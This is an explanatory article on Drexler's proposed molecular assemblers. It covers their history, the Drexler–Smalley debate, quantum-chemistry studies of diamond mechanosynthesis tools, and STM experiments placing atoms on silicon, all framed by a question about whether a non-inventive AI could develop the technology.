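# Drexler's molecular assemblers, and whether building them would take an AI that can invent

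## What Drexler proposed

A molecular assembler is a proposed machine, far too small to see, that would build objects by holding reactive molecules and pushing them together at chosen points, so that each atom of the product ends up where the designer wants it. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler outlined the idea in 1981, named it in 1986 and published a long technical analysis in 1992. The wider technology is called molecular nanotechnology. No one has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described.

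The assembler has since become a stock example in forecasts about artificial intelligence. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a large population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology, among other things, within a year or two of starting work. Epoch AI complains that forecasters have thought hard about how capable such AIs might be and very little about how hard any given technology is to develop. One objection to forecasts like Cotra's is that assemblers would need inventive science, so an AI that can't invent could not build them. The essay *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* gives some support to the claim that inventive science is needed, since it holds that the technology requires a significant amount of basic research. But basic research can be largely careful measurement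 by known methods, and whether the missing work is of that kind or needs real invention depends first on the chemistry and engineering involved.

Here, inventive science means research that must originate a new concept, method or instrument, beyond applying, combining or optimising known ones. A non-inventive AI is a hypothetical AI that applies and combines existing knowledge at expert level or above but does not do inventive science. A tailor who cuts a suit for a customer of unusual build makes a new garment, and may need great skill, but uses techniques the trade already has. The Swiss engineer George de Mestral added a technique that no tailor had when he studied burrs from a dog's coat under a microscope and worked out how to make a fastener from woven hooks and loops.

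The boundary is disputed. A strict judge could say that the fastener only combined a known plant mechanism with known weaving. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, draws the line using Einstein's work on general relativity. Zahavy concedes that a current language model (an AI trained mainly on text) could plausibly deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if someone supplied them, but argues that neither deduction nor generalising from data explains how the assumptions were formed. Others doubt that the line falls there, or that today's systems stay on one side of it. The AI researcher Abram Demski reports Cole Wyeth's view that language models solve unfamiliar problems by standard methods but cannot do novel research, which is close to the definition of a non-inventive AI. Demski finds it plausible that Wyeth is wrong. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models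 Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) attributes the difficulty of settling the question partly to the tests, because a high score may reflect questions that a model had already met in training.

### From Feynman's talk to *Nanosystems*

Histories of the subject usually begin with a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) started with the problem of writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin, which takes a 25,000-fold reduction, and then turned to small machines. He proposed making them with a series of remote-controlled hands. An operator uses a pair of quarter-scale hands to make a lathe, other tools and another pair of hands a quarter the size of the first, then repeats the process with the smaller pair. After six rounds, everything is about 4,000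 times smaller. Precision has to be restored in every round, because the irregularities of the larger tools would otherwise be too great for the smaller ones to work. If each set of hands also makes ten copies, the number of machines grows as their size falls, and a billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would need less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe.

Near the end of his talk, Feynman asked whether people might one day "arrange the atoms one by one the way we want them", leaving aside chemically unstable arrangements. Nothing in physics seemed to forbid it. On how this would work, he said only that a physicist would put the atoms where the chemist said, and he joked that by the time the equipment worked, chemists would have learned to make anything anyway. Strong (2004), in *Protein Nanomachines*, says many consider the talk the first lecture on nanotechnology. But according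 to the 2026 essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*, the talk was very little discussed before the 1980s and does not contain the word "nanotechnology".

Drexler, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed working in the opposite direction. Living cells already contain machines with their atoms in definite places, so engineers could start at the molecular scale instead of working down to it. *Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) set out the route in stages. Engineers would first learn to design proteins, the chain molecules that do most of the mechanical and chemical work in cells. The proteins would assemble themselves into machines that can position reactive groups of atoms. Those machines would then build a second generation of machines out of compact, strongly bonded solids. The second generation could work without water and at temperatures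 that would destroy a protein.

Drexler argued openly by analogy. A table in the paper pairs the parts of a machine shop with parts of a cell: struts with microtubules, motors with the rotary motor that drives a swimming bacterium, clamps with the pockets where enzymes hold their targets, and the punched tape of an automatic machine tool with genes. Drexler wrote that anyone who denies that advanced molecular machines are feasible must hold that protein design will stay out of reach indefinitely, that complex machines cannot be made of proteins, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. The second claim is false, because cells already contain complex protein machines. The analogy is much weaker against the third, because nature has no example to copy. Drexler relied there on the range of structures that organic chemists can already make and on a machine's ability to choose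 the site of each reaction. Drexler also acknowledged that the work would be long ("It would be foolish to minimize the time and effort"), and the paper contains no design for the machine that would take the technology from protein to solid materials.

*Engines of Creation* (1986) brought the idea to the general public and supplied the word "assembler". In the text reprinted in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), assemblers would join atoms "in virtually any stable pattern", adding a few atoms to the workpiece at each step. They would also build more assemblers. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote the book's list of what this copying requires: raw materials, energy, a molecular tape of instructions, and a reader to turn the tape into arm movements. They also quote its estimate that an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one could move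 fifty million times faster, so a million movements a second would be slow.

Even so, one assembler would be nearly useless because it would build so slowly. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and a single arm placing a million atoms per second would need some 1.6 billion years to assemble it. Self-replication was attractive because one machine could copy itself until there were trillions. *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*, published by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded, traces the early emphasis on self-replication to the biological model behind the 1981 paper. In the book, Drexler also forecast that these developments would "sweep the world within ten to fifty years", which means by 2036 at the latest.

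*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of a Stanford course and Drexler's doctoral thesis, is a more technical book, with equations, and its central machine is a factory instead of an assembler. Rows of fixed mechanisms move molecules along and join them into small blocks, which larger mechanisms join into bigger ones. Freitas and Merkle summarise the design as ten stages that turn a solution of small organic molecules into a product of about a kilogram in about an hour. Later writers call such a machine a nanofactory. Its working parts are as small as an assembler's, but they are fixed in place, each does a narrow job, and none carries the instructions or equipment to copy itself. The factory as a whole could still make the pieces of another factory.

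Drexler came to regard the 1986 machine as an engineering mistake. In a letter added to the anniversary edition, Drexler calls the approach of replicating assemblers "needlessly complex and inefficient" and writes that no one needs to build tiny self-replicating machines at all. Critics often attacked the older design or a more ambitious one. The phrase "universal assembler", for instance, comes from a section heading. In *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), notes from an investigation of the subject by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Drexler denies ever having proposed a device that could make any possible object, and complains that the chemist Richard Smalley attacked the proposal as if it required one. According to the notes, the two books also differ in their standard of proof. *Engines of Creation* tried to find the outer boundary of what might ever be possible, while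 *Nanosystems* made a narrower and more conservative case. An objection that rules out the free-floating assembler may therefore not apply to the factory, though someone would still have to build the first factory.

### The promised products

Drexler's early examples of what assemblers would make possible were ambitious. They included diamond fibre about fifty times as strong as the same weight of aluminium, "disassemblers" that would take an object apart layer by layer and record where its atoms had been, and mechanical computers the size of a bacterium. The 1981 paper had already proposed repairing frozen tissue, including the brain. By 2006 the examples were more commercial. A ten-kilogram factory would make its own weight in goods within hours, such as a stack of laptops with a billion processors each, a package of a trillion cell-sized medical devices, or hundreds of square metres of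 tough sheet that turns sunlight into electricity. Drexler expected raw materials to be the main cost, so the solar sheet would cost about one cent per square metre.

Some of Drexler's claims became more modest as his analysis became more rigorous. In 1986 he predicted that a computer in a box one micrometre wide (a thousandth of a millimetre) would hold a billion bytes. In his 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, a computer of that volume holds "a few megabytes", hundreds of times less. He also said that nanofactories were unlikely within the next ten years, though a well-organised effort might manage it, and none was built in that time.

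### How the word changed its meaning

The industry now called "nanotechnology" has almost nothing to do with assemblers. It makes particles, coatings and devices with features measured in nanometres, mostly by bulk chemistry, in which enormous numbers of molecules react or settle into place together. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* lists three successes: quantum dots, which are crystals 1 to 10 nanometres across, used in television screens, whose colour depends on their size; lipid nanoparticles, the fatty capsules that carry the active ingredient of mRNA vaccines; and computer chips. None of them involves a machine that positions one molecule against another.

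The two meanings of "nanotechnology" separated around 2000. President Clinton quoted Feynman's question about arranging atoms when he announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme that has since spent, on the highest estimate, a little over $45 billion. Drexler, who is an interested party, says that researchers already working on small particles and thin films found that the new label drew much more interest to their work, but were then embarrassed by popular fears of self-copying "nanobots". By his account, the initiative's organisers therefore excluded molecular manufacturing. The essay on nanotechnology and AI presents the same history as a defeat for the mechanical picture, which it says lost because control at that scale depends on chemistry. It seems safer to say that bulk chemistry produced things to sell and the assembler did not. The commercial success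 of quantum dots is weak evidence about whether a mechanical arm could place a molecule.

### Bonds, heat and instruments

Whether such an arm could work depends on a few quantities from chemistry and physics. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres (billionths of a metre) apart, so an arm that strays by that much may reach the wrong atom.

Those atoms are held together by covalent bonds, in which two atoms share a pair of electrons. The bonds fix the distances between atoms and, in a solid like diamond, the angles too, which is why diamond is so stiff. If a molecule loses one atom, such as a hydrogen, the remaining fragment can have an unpaired electron, which makes it a radical. Most radicals bond readily to whatever they touch, which is useful where the assembler is adding atoms but causes unwanted reactions elsewhere.

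Chemists and physicists often measure the energy of a chemical bond in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing a voltage of one volt, and breaking a typical single bond between two carbon atoms takes about 3.6 electronvolts. Heat is the random jostling of atoms, and its natural unit of energy is kT, Boltzmann's constant k multiplied by the absolute temperature T. At room temperature, kT is about 0.026 electronvolts. Occasionally the jostling concentrates far more energy than that in one place, but the chance of its supplying an energy E at a given moment falls off roughly as e^(−E/kT). Suppose the atoms in a reaction make ten trillion attempts a second to cross an energy barrier, a typical rate of vibration. At room temperature, they cross a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts about 40,000 times a second and a barrier of 1 electronvolt about once every two hours.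 Crossing a barrier of 2 electronvolts would take longer than the age of the universe. A designer of molecular machines therefore wants low barriers for the intended reactions and high barriers for all others.

The scanning tunnelling microscope, or STM, is the instrument closest to Drexler's arm. It holds a metal needle, ideally ending in a single atom, less than a nanometre above a conductive surface. A small voltage makes electrons cross the gap through a quantum effect called tunnelling, and the current drops about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometres the gap widens. As the needle sweeps across the surface, a control circuit moves it up and down to keep the current steady. Recording these movements produces a map of the surface detailed enough to show single atoms. An operator can also drag an atom sideways or knock it loose by bringing the needle closer or applying a pulse of voltage.

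Where no experiment exists, the evidence comes from quantum-chemistry calculations. The chemist specifies the atoms and the positions of their nuclei, and a computer solves an approximate form of the equation that governs the electrons to find the energy of that arrangement. Repeating the calculation for many arrangements gives an energy landscape in which valleys are stable structures and the lowest pass between two valleys is the barrier to a reaction. The rule above then gives the reaction's rate. An error of only 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted rate at room temperature about fiftyfold. The calculations also cover only the arrangements the chemist thought to include, and they don't show how to make the first of them.

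## How one mechanically guided reaction would work

In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random and in every orientation, and the product depends on which parts of them react most readily. An assembler would instead control where they meet, an approach called mechanosynthesis. The most closely studied case is a tool for building diamond two carbon atoms at a time, which Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas first described in 2002. The *Annotated Bibliography on Diamond Mechanosynthesis* from the Nanofactory Collaboration, the research network they led, lists a dozen theoretical works on carbon-placing tools for diamond and no experiments. The evidence about this tool therefore consists of quantum-chemistry calculations.

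### One cycle of the tool

The surface of a diamond is normally covered in hydrogen. Each hydrogen atom occupies a site where new carbon could bond, so some hydrogen has to come off before carbon can be added. The proposed tool for removing it ends in two carbon atoms joined by a triple bond, and the outer one is missing its usual hydrogen. That outer carbon binds hydrogen with an energy of about 5.8 electronvolts, compared with a little over 4 for a carbon in diamond. When the tip touches a hydrogen atom on the surface, the atom moves to the tip and stays there, because moving back would take more than an electronvolt.

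Adding carbon takes a different tool, one that carries a pair of carbon atoms called a dimer. Merkle and Freitas (2003), in *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, started from adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms arranged as in diamond. They fused two cages and put a silicon or germanium atom at one corner of each, so that the dimer forms a bridge between the two corners. Both elements bond much as carbon does but less strongly, especially germanium. In a complete tool, a larger version of this structure would sit at the end of a rigid handle that a scanning microscope could move.

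The tool has to hold the dimer fairly weakly, and also strain it so that it reacts readily with whatever it meets. A triple-bonded pair normally lies in a straight line with the atoms on either side. The germanium tool bends that line to an angle of about 119 degrees.

The machine lowers the tool onto a patch of bare diamond. The dimer's triple bond opens, and the dimer bonds to the surface while still attached to the tool. The distance between its two atoms grows from 0.128 to 0.160 nanometres, slightly longer than a single bond in diamond. The machine then pulls the tool back. If the bonds between carbon and germanium break, the dimer stays behind as part of the crystal, but if the bonds to the surface break instead, the tool carries the dimer away.

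After a success, the empty tool needs another dimer. Acetylene gas can supply one, since each molecule has two carbon atoms and two hydrogen atoms. A molecule attaches to the empty corners, and a hydrogen-removing tool then strips off both hydrogens. With germanium, attachment has a barrier of about 1.5 electronvolts. On the figures in Zyvex Labs' patent *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, refilling one germanium tool in acetylene at two atmospheres would take about 65 million years at room temperature, but only seven minutes at 600 kelvin (327 °C). Loaded tools also have to be kept apart, because if two meet, the dimer on one can pull hydrogen off the other. The barrier to that reaction is only 0.48 electronvolts, which room-temperature heat crosses easily, so loaded tools stored loose in a bottle would ruin each other.

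### Why letting go is hard

The tool is too small to have jaws that open, so the machine can release the dimer only by pulling the tool away. This puts the same tension on the bonds above and below the dimer. The design assumes that a carbon–germanium bond is weaker than a carbon–carbon bond and will break first. David Mann and three colleagues, including Merkle and Freitas, tested this assumption in 2004, and Zyvex Labs describes the calculation in its patent. The model surface was a slab of 160 carbon atoms, with 40 hydrogen atoms capping its underside. The team computed the energy of the tool and surface at a series of separations as the tool approached and as it withdrew.

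| | Germanium tool | Silicon tool |
|---|---|---|
| Energy released when the dimer bonds to the surface | 3.69 eV | 3.53 eV |
| Energy needed to withdraw and leave the dimer | 4.35 eV | 5.38 eV |
| Energy needed to withdraw and take the dimer back | 3.69 eV | 3.53 eV |
| Simulated withdrawals that left the dimer | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Leaving the carbon behind takes more energy than taking it away, by 0.66 electronvolts with germanium and 1.85 with silicon. Zyvex Labs concludes that the tools are better at removing dimers than at depositing them. The arm of a scanning microscope can pull hard enough to supply the energy, since 4.35 electronvolts spread over a fifth of a nanometre requires an average force of about 3.5 billionths of a newton. But the machine cannot direct the pull at one set of bonds.

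The assumption failed because comparing one bond with another ignores how the atoms bond afterwards. Merkle and Freitas had worked out part of this a year earlier. Taking the dimer off a germanium tool breaks two carbon–germanium bonds, which takes about 4.8 electronvolts each. The two bare germanium atoms can then bond to each other, which releases about 2.8 electronvolts and reduces the net energy required to 6.8. The diamond surface probably recovers some energy in the same way. In the bare slab, neighbouring surface atoms sit 0.144 nanometres apart, which is between the lengths of a single and a double bond. This suggests that they share their spare electrons, lose some of that sharing when they bond to the dimer, and regain it when the dimer leaves. Merkle and Freitas also found that a silicon tool binds its dimer slightly more strongly than an all-carbon version would, and warned that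 it might not release the dimer on some diamond surfaces.

They were less worried about the accuracy of their method. They expected a typical error of up to about 0.14 electronvolts, enough to change the predicted main product of an ordinary reaction. But they argued that this shouldn't matter here, because a positioned tool meets the surface only at the desired place and in the desired orientation, which largely rules out alternative reactions. That is a good argument about the tool's approach, but it doesn't cover the withdrawal, because both outcomes start from the same atoms in the same places.

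The 2004 team also simulated the withdrawal, five times with each tool. Each run lasted a picosecond (a trillionth of a second), while a force on the tool's six outermost carbon atoms pulled it away from the surface. The germanium tool failed four times and the silicon tool failed all five. With so few runs, one success in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent, so the runs alone hardly distinguish germanium from silicon. The energies are better evidence that germanium is the less bad choice.

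The success rate of one in five may also be too high. If the atoms had time to settle into the outcome with the lowest energy, a gap of 0.66 electronvolts would mean that the germanium tool left its dimer only about once in a hundred billion withdrawals at room temperature. Zyvex Labs attributes the higher rate to some 17 electronvolts of internal energy in the model. But that is roughly all the heat in a model of about 250 atoms, spread over hundreds of vibrations, and very little of it would be in the right bonds at the right moment. The speed of the pull is a more plausible cause. A real microscope that took a millisecond to withdraw would be a billion times slower than the simulated pull, giving the atoms far more time to settle.

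### The 2006 simulation

Two years later, Peng, Freitas, Merkle and colleagues (2006) reported much better results for the same germanium tool in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*. The tool could place a dimer at up to 300 kelvin, about room temperature. The silicon tool worked at 80 kelvin but was not controllable at 300. A tin version released the dimer but was left distorted. With the germanium tool, the team also placed a second dimer one space away from the first and then fitted a third into the gap.

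The 2004 and 2006 simulations both used a 200-atom surface, so the size of the model does not explain the change, though the Nanofactory Collaboration stresses that the 2006 simulation used a full surface of that size. The 2006 team withdrew the tool by a different method, moving it in steps and simulating the motion of the atoms at each one. The study took more than 100,000 processor hours, about twice as many as its predecessor. The paper's abstract does not explain the reversal or give the number of successes and failures.

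One possible explanation is that the final energies do not determine where the dimer ends up. Once the tool has risen far enough, the dimer can no longer cross from one side to the other. Whichever bonds have stretched furthest by then will break, even if that leads to the higher-energy outcome. Chemists call this kinetic control, and the 2004 team said it might make the design work. In that case both simulations could be right about the particular withdrawals they modelled, and success would depend on how the machine pulls the tool away. One of the simulations could also be wrong. The 2006 result shows that the tool can work in a simulation, but not that it works reliably. Even a tool that failed only once in a hundred attempts would complete a thousand placements without a mistake about four times in 100,000.

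A dimer that stays on the surface can still settle in the wrong arrangement. Another 2004 calculation by Peng, Freitas and Merkle found 19 arrangements for a second dimer close to the first. Five of these are traps, separated from the best arrangement by a barrier of more than 0.5 electronvolts. With three dimers there are 35 arrangements and ten traps. At room temperature, heat would free a dimer from a trap only just over 0.5 electronvolts deep in well under a millisecond. At 80 kelvin the dimer would stay there for longer than the age of the universe, so the cold that makes the silicon tool workable would also keep misplaced dimers where they are. Avoiding the traps takes accurate placement. Peng and colleagues found that an isolated dimer could be off by 0.05 nanometres in one direction and 0.1 in the other, but a dimer placed between two others could be off by only 0.03 nanometres in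 its tightest direction, a fifth of the length of a bond.

### Other ways to let go

Drexler had proposed a different way to release carbon. The tool would hold a carbon atom by a double bond, which has one part along the line between the atoms and a weaker part that depends on their electron clouds overlapping side by side. Once the carbon had bonded to the workpiece, the machine would twist the tool by 90 degrees. This would end the overlap and break the weaker part, leaving only the other part for a straight pull to break. Stephen Walch and Merkle calculated in 1998 that the sequence was feasible on one face of a diamond crystal. On another face, the carbon attached itself to a single surface atom instead of bridging two, and the tool could not usefully add it there.

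*Design and Analysis of a Molecular Tool for Carbon Transfer in Mechanosynthesis* (Allis and Drexler, 2005) addresses the energy problem with a tool called DC10c, a stiff hydrocarbon that holds the dimer by strained bonds. When the dimer leaves, the electrons at the two empty sites spread out over a ring of atoms, which makes the empty tool much more stable. Giving up the dimer to diamond, graphene or nanotube-like structures would release more than 1.6 electronvolts on average. Allis and Drexler consider this compatible with about one failed transfer in 10²⁴ at room temperature. They based that figure on the energies and did not simulate the tool withdrawing from a full diamond surface, the step that caused problems for the earlier design. Still, their work suggests that the 2004 failure was a fault of one design, which they corrected, at least on paper, with standard chemical principles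 and software.

### A minimal set of tools

In *Horizontal Ge-Substituted Polymantane-Based C2 Dimer Placement Tooltip Motifs for Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2006), Freitas, Allis and Merkle systematically searched cage molecules containing germanium and examined in detail 24 possible tools for placing carbon dimers. When introducing the work, one of the three acknowledged that no single tool could be expected to build every structure, just as a familiar reaction needs different conditions on different materials.

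In *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) proposed nine tools that would be enough to build diamond. Of the three main tools, one removes a hydrogen atom, one adds a hydrogen atom and one places a dimer. The other six are mostly used to make and reload those three. Two of the six are cages, each with one reactive atom, that act as handles. Three carry small groups containing carbon, germanium or both, and the last is a hydrogen-removing tool joined to one of the handles.

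Freitas and Merkle worked out 65 reaction sequences for the set of nine tools, with 328 steps in total, and calculated 354 side reactions that could spoil them. The tools could make and recharge one another from a few simple gases, as well as build flat diamond surfaces, carbon chains and graphene. This matters because if the tools could be made only by some other, unspecified machine, the proposal would still have to explain how to build that machine. The first set would still have to be made without existing tools. Freitas and Merkle expected only moderate reliability at room temperature.

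Proponents acknowledge that gaps remain. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* lists the need for reactions that make the curved and strained parts required for bearings and gears, and for reactions that use elements beyond carbon and hydrogen. It also lists as an open question whether the basic chemistry is reliable enough to proceed without checking each step. Small changes in a tool's tilt could alter the energy a reaction releases, its energy barrier and its reliability, so the need for checking could differ for each of the hundreds of steps.

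### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering the hollow carbon molecules fullerenes, criticized the idea of the assembler in *Scientific American* in 2001. He assumed that a machine could control a reaction only by gripping every atom involved. He argued that the machine's fingers would be too fat for enough of them to fit around the reaction site, because they would be made of atoms too. They would also be too sticky, since an atom that bonds to a finger may not come off. Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces that letter and three more between the two men.

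Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole molecules, whose atoms are held in place by their bonds. The published designs support him. Merkle and Freitas's tool has to be gripped only at one end of a rigid cage, and the cage's bonds keep the dimer in place. The fat-fingers objection therefore fails. Smalley's extension of it, that a molecule would need even more fingers than a single atom because it contains several, overlooks the bonds between those atoms.

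The sticky-fingers objection is harder to dismiss, though Drexler treated it as part of the same straw man. The germanium tool holds its carbon by chemical bonds, and in the 2004 calculation it usually failed to release it. Stickiness is a real constraint because every tool has to leave its carbon on the workpiece when it withdraws. DC10c appears to meet that constraint in calculations, so the objection does not prove that such tools are impossible.

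Much of the exchange then concerned a misunderstanding. Drexler had written that assemblers, like enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein-building machines), neither have nor need fingers. Smalley took this to mean that assemblers would contain enzymes, and asked where the enzymes would come from and how the machine would replace damaged ones. He added that enzymes work only in water and so could never build silicon crystals, steel, copper or aluminium. Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes, and that chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would do what a solvent or catalyst normally does.

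Smalley's claim about water was wrong even in 2003. Manufacturers already grew diamond films from hot gases, without liquid or enzymes, and chemists had used some enzymes in nearly dry organic solvents since the 1980s. Smalley insisted in the final letter that any enzyme-like tool "will need a liquid medium", but gave no reason that would apply to a rigid tool in a vacuum.

Smalley had a better argument in the same letter. He wrote that pushing two molecules together no more guarantees the right reaction than pushing a boy and a girl together makes them fall in love. A robot arm moves in a few directions, he argued, while the atoms in a reaction can move in many more, so the usual result will be an unwanted reaction. The reply is that the arm doesn't have to steer every atom if the energy landscape confines the ones it can't steer. The hydrogen-removing tool relies on this, but someone has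 to check the landscape for each reaction. Drexler wrote that "suitably chosen reactants" would allow millions of steps a second with the reliability of digital switches, a claim that depends heavily on the choice of reactants. Three months later, the 2004 paper reported that the germanium tool failed four times in five.

Smalley predicted that mechanosynthesis would work reliably for only "a very, very short list" of reactions and products. Drexler accepted some limit, since he advised anyone who got the wrong product to change the conditions or choose another target. The 2008 tool set is the best theoretical reply to Smalley. It has hundreds of steps, but nearly all of them make one family of carbon structures, and it leaves out the curved and strained parts that machinery would need. Calculation can't settle how many of those steps would work in practice. When Smalley wrote, the only experimental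 example of purely mechanical bonding in a vacuum came from a team in Osaka that had pressed a silicon atom out of a surface and put one back.

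## What laboratories have built atom by atom

In 1990, more than a decade before the Osaka experiment, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used the needle of a scanning tunnelling microscope to drag 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface and spell the company's name. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so they were moving atoms without making chemical bonds. The atoms rested in shallow dips in the metal at about 4 kelvin and would not have stayed there at room temperature.

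The Osaka team worked with covalent bonds, using an atomic force microscope (AFM). An AFM has a sharp tip on a tiny springy beam, and senses a surface by how the force on the tip changes the beam's vibration. The team's 2003 experiment on silicon used only the tip's pressure, with no voltage between tip and surface. Abe and Sugimoto's *"Atomic Pen" Performed with Force Microscopy* describes the "atomic pen" the group had developed by 2008. The group pressed the tip against the surface until the tip's last atom changed places with a surface atom, and repeated the swap to draw patterns at room temperature. But each swap only replaces one atom in an existing layer with another, so the pen cannot build upwards. The end of the tip was also whatever atoms had gathered there, not a chemical tool that someone had designed.

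### The attempt on diamond

None of this work involved diamond, the material Freitas and Merkle had designed their tools for. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham and a public critic of Drexler's proposals, complained that no one had managed even the most basic step, removing a hydrogen atom from a diamond surface. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him as saying that "there has not been a single mechanosynthesis experiment", which is fair for diamond but overlooks the Osaka work on silicon. Moriarty then set out to try it himself, in a project that began in October 2008 with £1.53 million of British government research money. The Foresight Institute notes that Freitas and Merkle's institute was a partner.

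Moriarty gave up on diamond after ten months, having obtained only a few poorly resolved images. Silicon is easier to work with. An experimenter can get large flat terraces by passing a current through the crystal to heat it to about 1,200 °C, then letting it cool. If the tip loses its atomic sharpness, a voltage pulse or a push into the surface usually restores it. Diamond surfaces take far more work to prepare, and diamond is too hard to repair a tip on, so whenever the tip went bad, the group had to move it to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. Without a clear image, they couldn't have told whether a hydrogen atom had come off. They therefore never tested the carbon-placing tools, and the project's failure is only weak evidence about whether those tools would work.

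The group switched to silicon, where it used force to manipulate the pairs of atoms that make up the surface. In an interview summarised by the Foresight Institute, Moriarty was confident that a computer would eventually be able to build a three-dimensional structure atom by atom, but doubted that anyone could scale the method up.

The imaging problem has since eased. *Atomic observation on diamond (001) surfaces with non-contact atomic force microscopy* (Zhang, Yasui and colleagues, 2024) reported the first images of individual carbon atoms on bare diamond, taken at room temperature. Bare diamond is hard to image because it conducts too poorly for an STM to work well and its atoms sit very close together. The team, which included Sugimoto, who worked on the atomic pen, used an AFM with a silicon tip that bonds briefly to the carbon beneath it. The bond pulls with up to 2.7 billionths of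 a newton, compared with 0.3 on hydrogen-covered diamond. It also leans to one side, so two carbon atoms 0.14 nanometres apart appear about 0.22 apart and are easier to distinguish. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same force could be used to manipulate atoms, but they only took images.

### Inverted-mode STM

A chemist who wants a particular reaction has to know what both reactants are. In an ordinary STM, one of them is the end of a metal needle, where the arrangement of atoms is uncontrolled. Experimenters often recondition the needle by touching it to the surface, which rearranges those atoms at random. CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government, found a way to avoid this problem. Freitas and Merkle have co-written papers from the company.

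In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) swapped the usual shapes of the microscope's probe and sample. They used a flat probe and a sample with sharp molecules standing on it. When a sharp object and a flat one pass each other, the microscope images the flat one, whichever is moving. Each molecule on the sample therefore produces an image of the probe above it, which lets the team see both sides of the reaction. This swap arguably counts as inventive science.

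The flat side is a silicon chip. The team etches it to leave a pyramid about 0.2 millimetres high, then heats it to 1,200 °C for five minutes. The heat blunts the point from a radius of under 20 nanometres to about 1,000, and leaves a clean terrace tens of nanometres across in which the atoms form a regular crystal. The team can renew the terrace at least a dozen times by heating it again. They had earlier tried to make such terraces inside the microscope by pushing the probe into the sample and applying a voltage, but that took from a few hours to a month and gave them little control over the result.

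The sharp objects are molecules that the company's chemists make by ordinary synthesis. Each has a cage like adamantane with a germanium atom at one corner, which makes it similar to the tool that Merkle and Freitas analysed in 2003. Three legs attach the cage to the sample. The germanium holds a pair of triple-bonded carbon atoms, capped with an iodine atom so that the pair can't react too early. The team evaporates a sparse coating of these molecules onto the sample. Many don't land upright, but those that do stand tallest and give the clearest images, so the operator can ignore the others.

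To remove a hydrogen atom from the chip, the operator images the chip with one molecule, then raises the voltage to around 4 volts to knock the iodine off the molecule. This exposes the same reactive end as in the theoretical hydrogen-removing tool for diamond. The operator lines the molecule up with the target, sets the voltage to zero, brings the two sides 200 picometres closer (a picometre is a thousandth of a nanometre), pulls back and takes another image. If nothing has changed, the next approach goes 50 picometres deeper. In Barrera and colleagues' illustrated example, the hydrogen moved when the approach reached 350 picometres. Finally, the operator checks the site with a second molecule.

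The team calculated that the transfer releases about 2 electronvolts, but that a barrier of 1.2 electronvolts blocks it at larger separations. Heat would take months to push the hydrogen over that barrier even at room temperature, and would never do so at 4 kelvin, where the team worked. The barrier shrinks to zero as the gap closes, so the machine's position controls when and where the reaction happens, as Drexler had proposed.

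The team removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, but it was the intended atom in only 20. They then tried to remove a second hydrogen across from the first gap, and took out one atom in all 24 trials, the right one in 21. The only failure to remove a single atom came when a tool broke between approaches and the next approach stripped a large patch of the chip. Removing one atom was therefore more reliable than hitting the intended one, and at these rates an operator would make a correct pair of gaps about five times in eight. One reason for the misses may be that a molecule without its iodine gives a blurrier image, so the operator has to work out the target's position from an earlier one.

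### Placing carbon

In May 2026 the company reported using the same molecule to deliver its two carbon atoms. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, again worked at 4 kelvin with a hydrogen-covered silicon chip. Atoms at the surface of this kind of silicon join in pairs, and the pairs line up in rows with troughs between them. One transfer went as follows:

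1. The operator removed two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough with voltage pulses, which left two silicon atoms ready to bond.
2. A higher voltage knocked the iodine off the tool, at a distance from the build site so that the iodine would not land there.
3. The operator centred the tool under the two reactive atoms, set the voltage to zero and switched off the automatic height control.
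4. The chip and tool came together and separated again, 50 picometres deeper each time, with an image after every attempt, until the image changed.
5. The operator moved to a fresh molecule and used it to image the result. Each further transfer also needed a fresh molecule.

In the fourth step, voltage prepared both reactants, and force alone then made and broke the bonds. The voltage pulses arguably provided much of the control, because the two bare silicon atoms they exposed largely determine where the carbon ends up. The 2025 experiment had already removed hydrogen by force, but voltage is more convenient because one molecule can clear many sites, whereas removal by force uses up a molecule for every hydrogen. The team has removed the iodine cap only with voltage or ultraviolet light.

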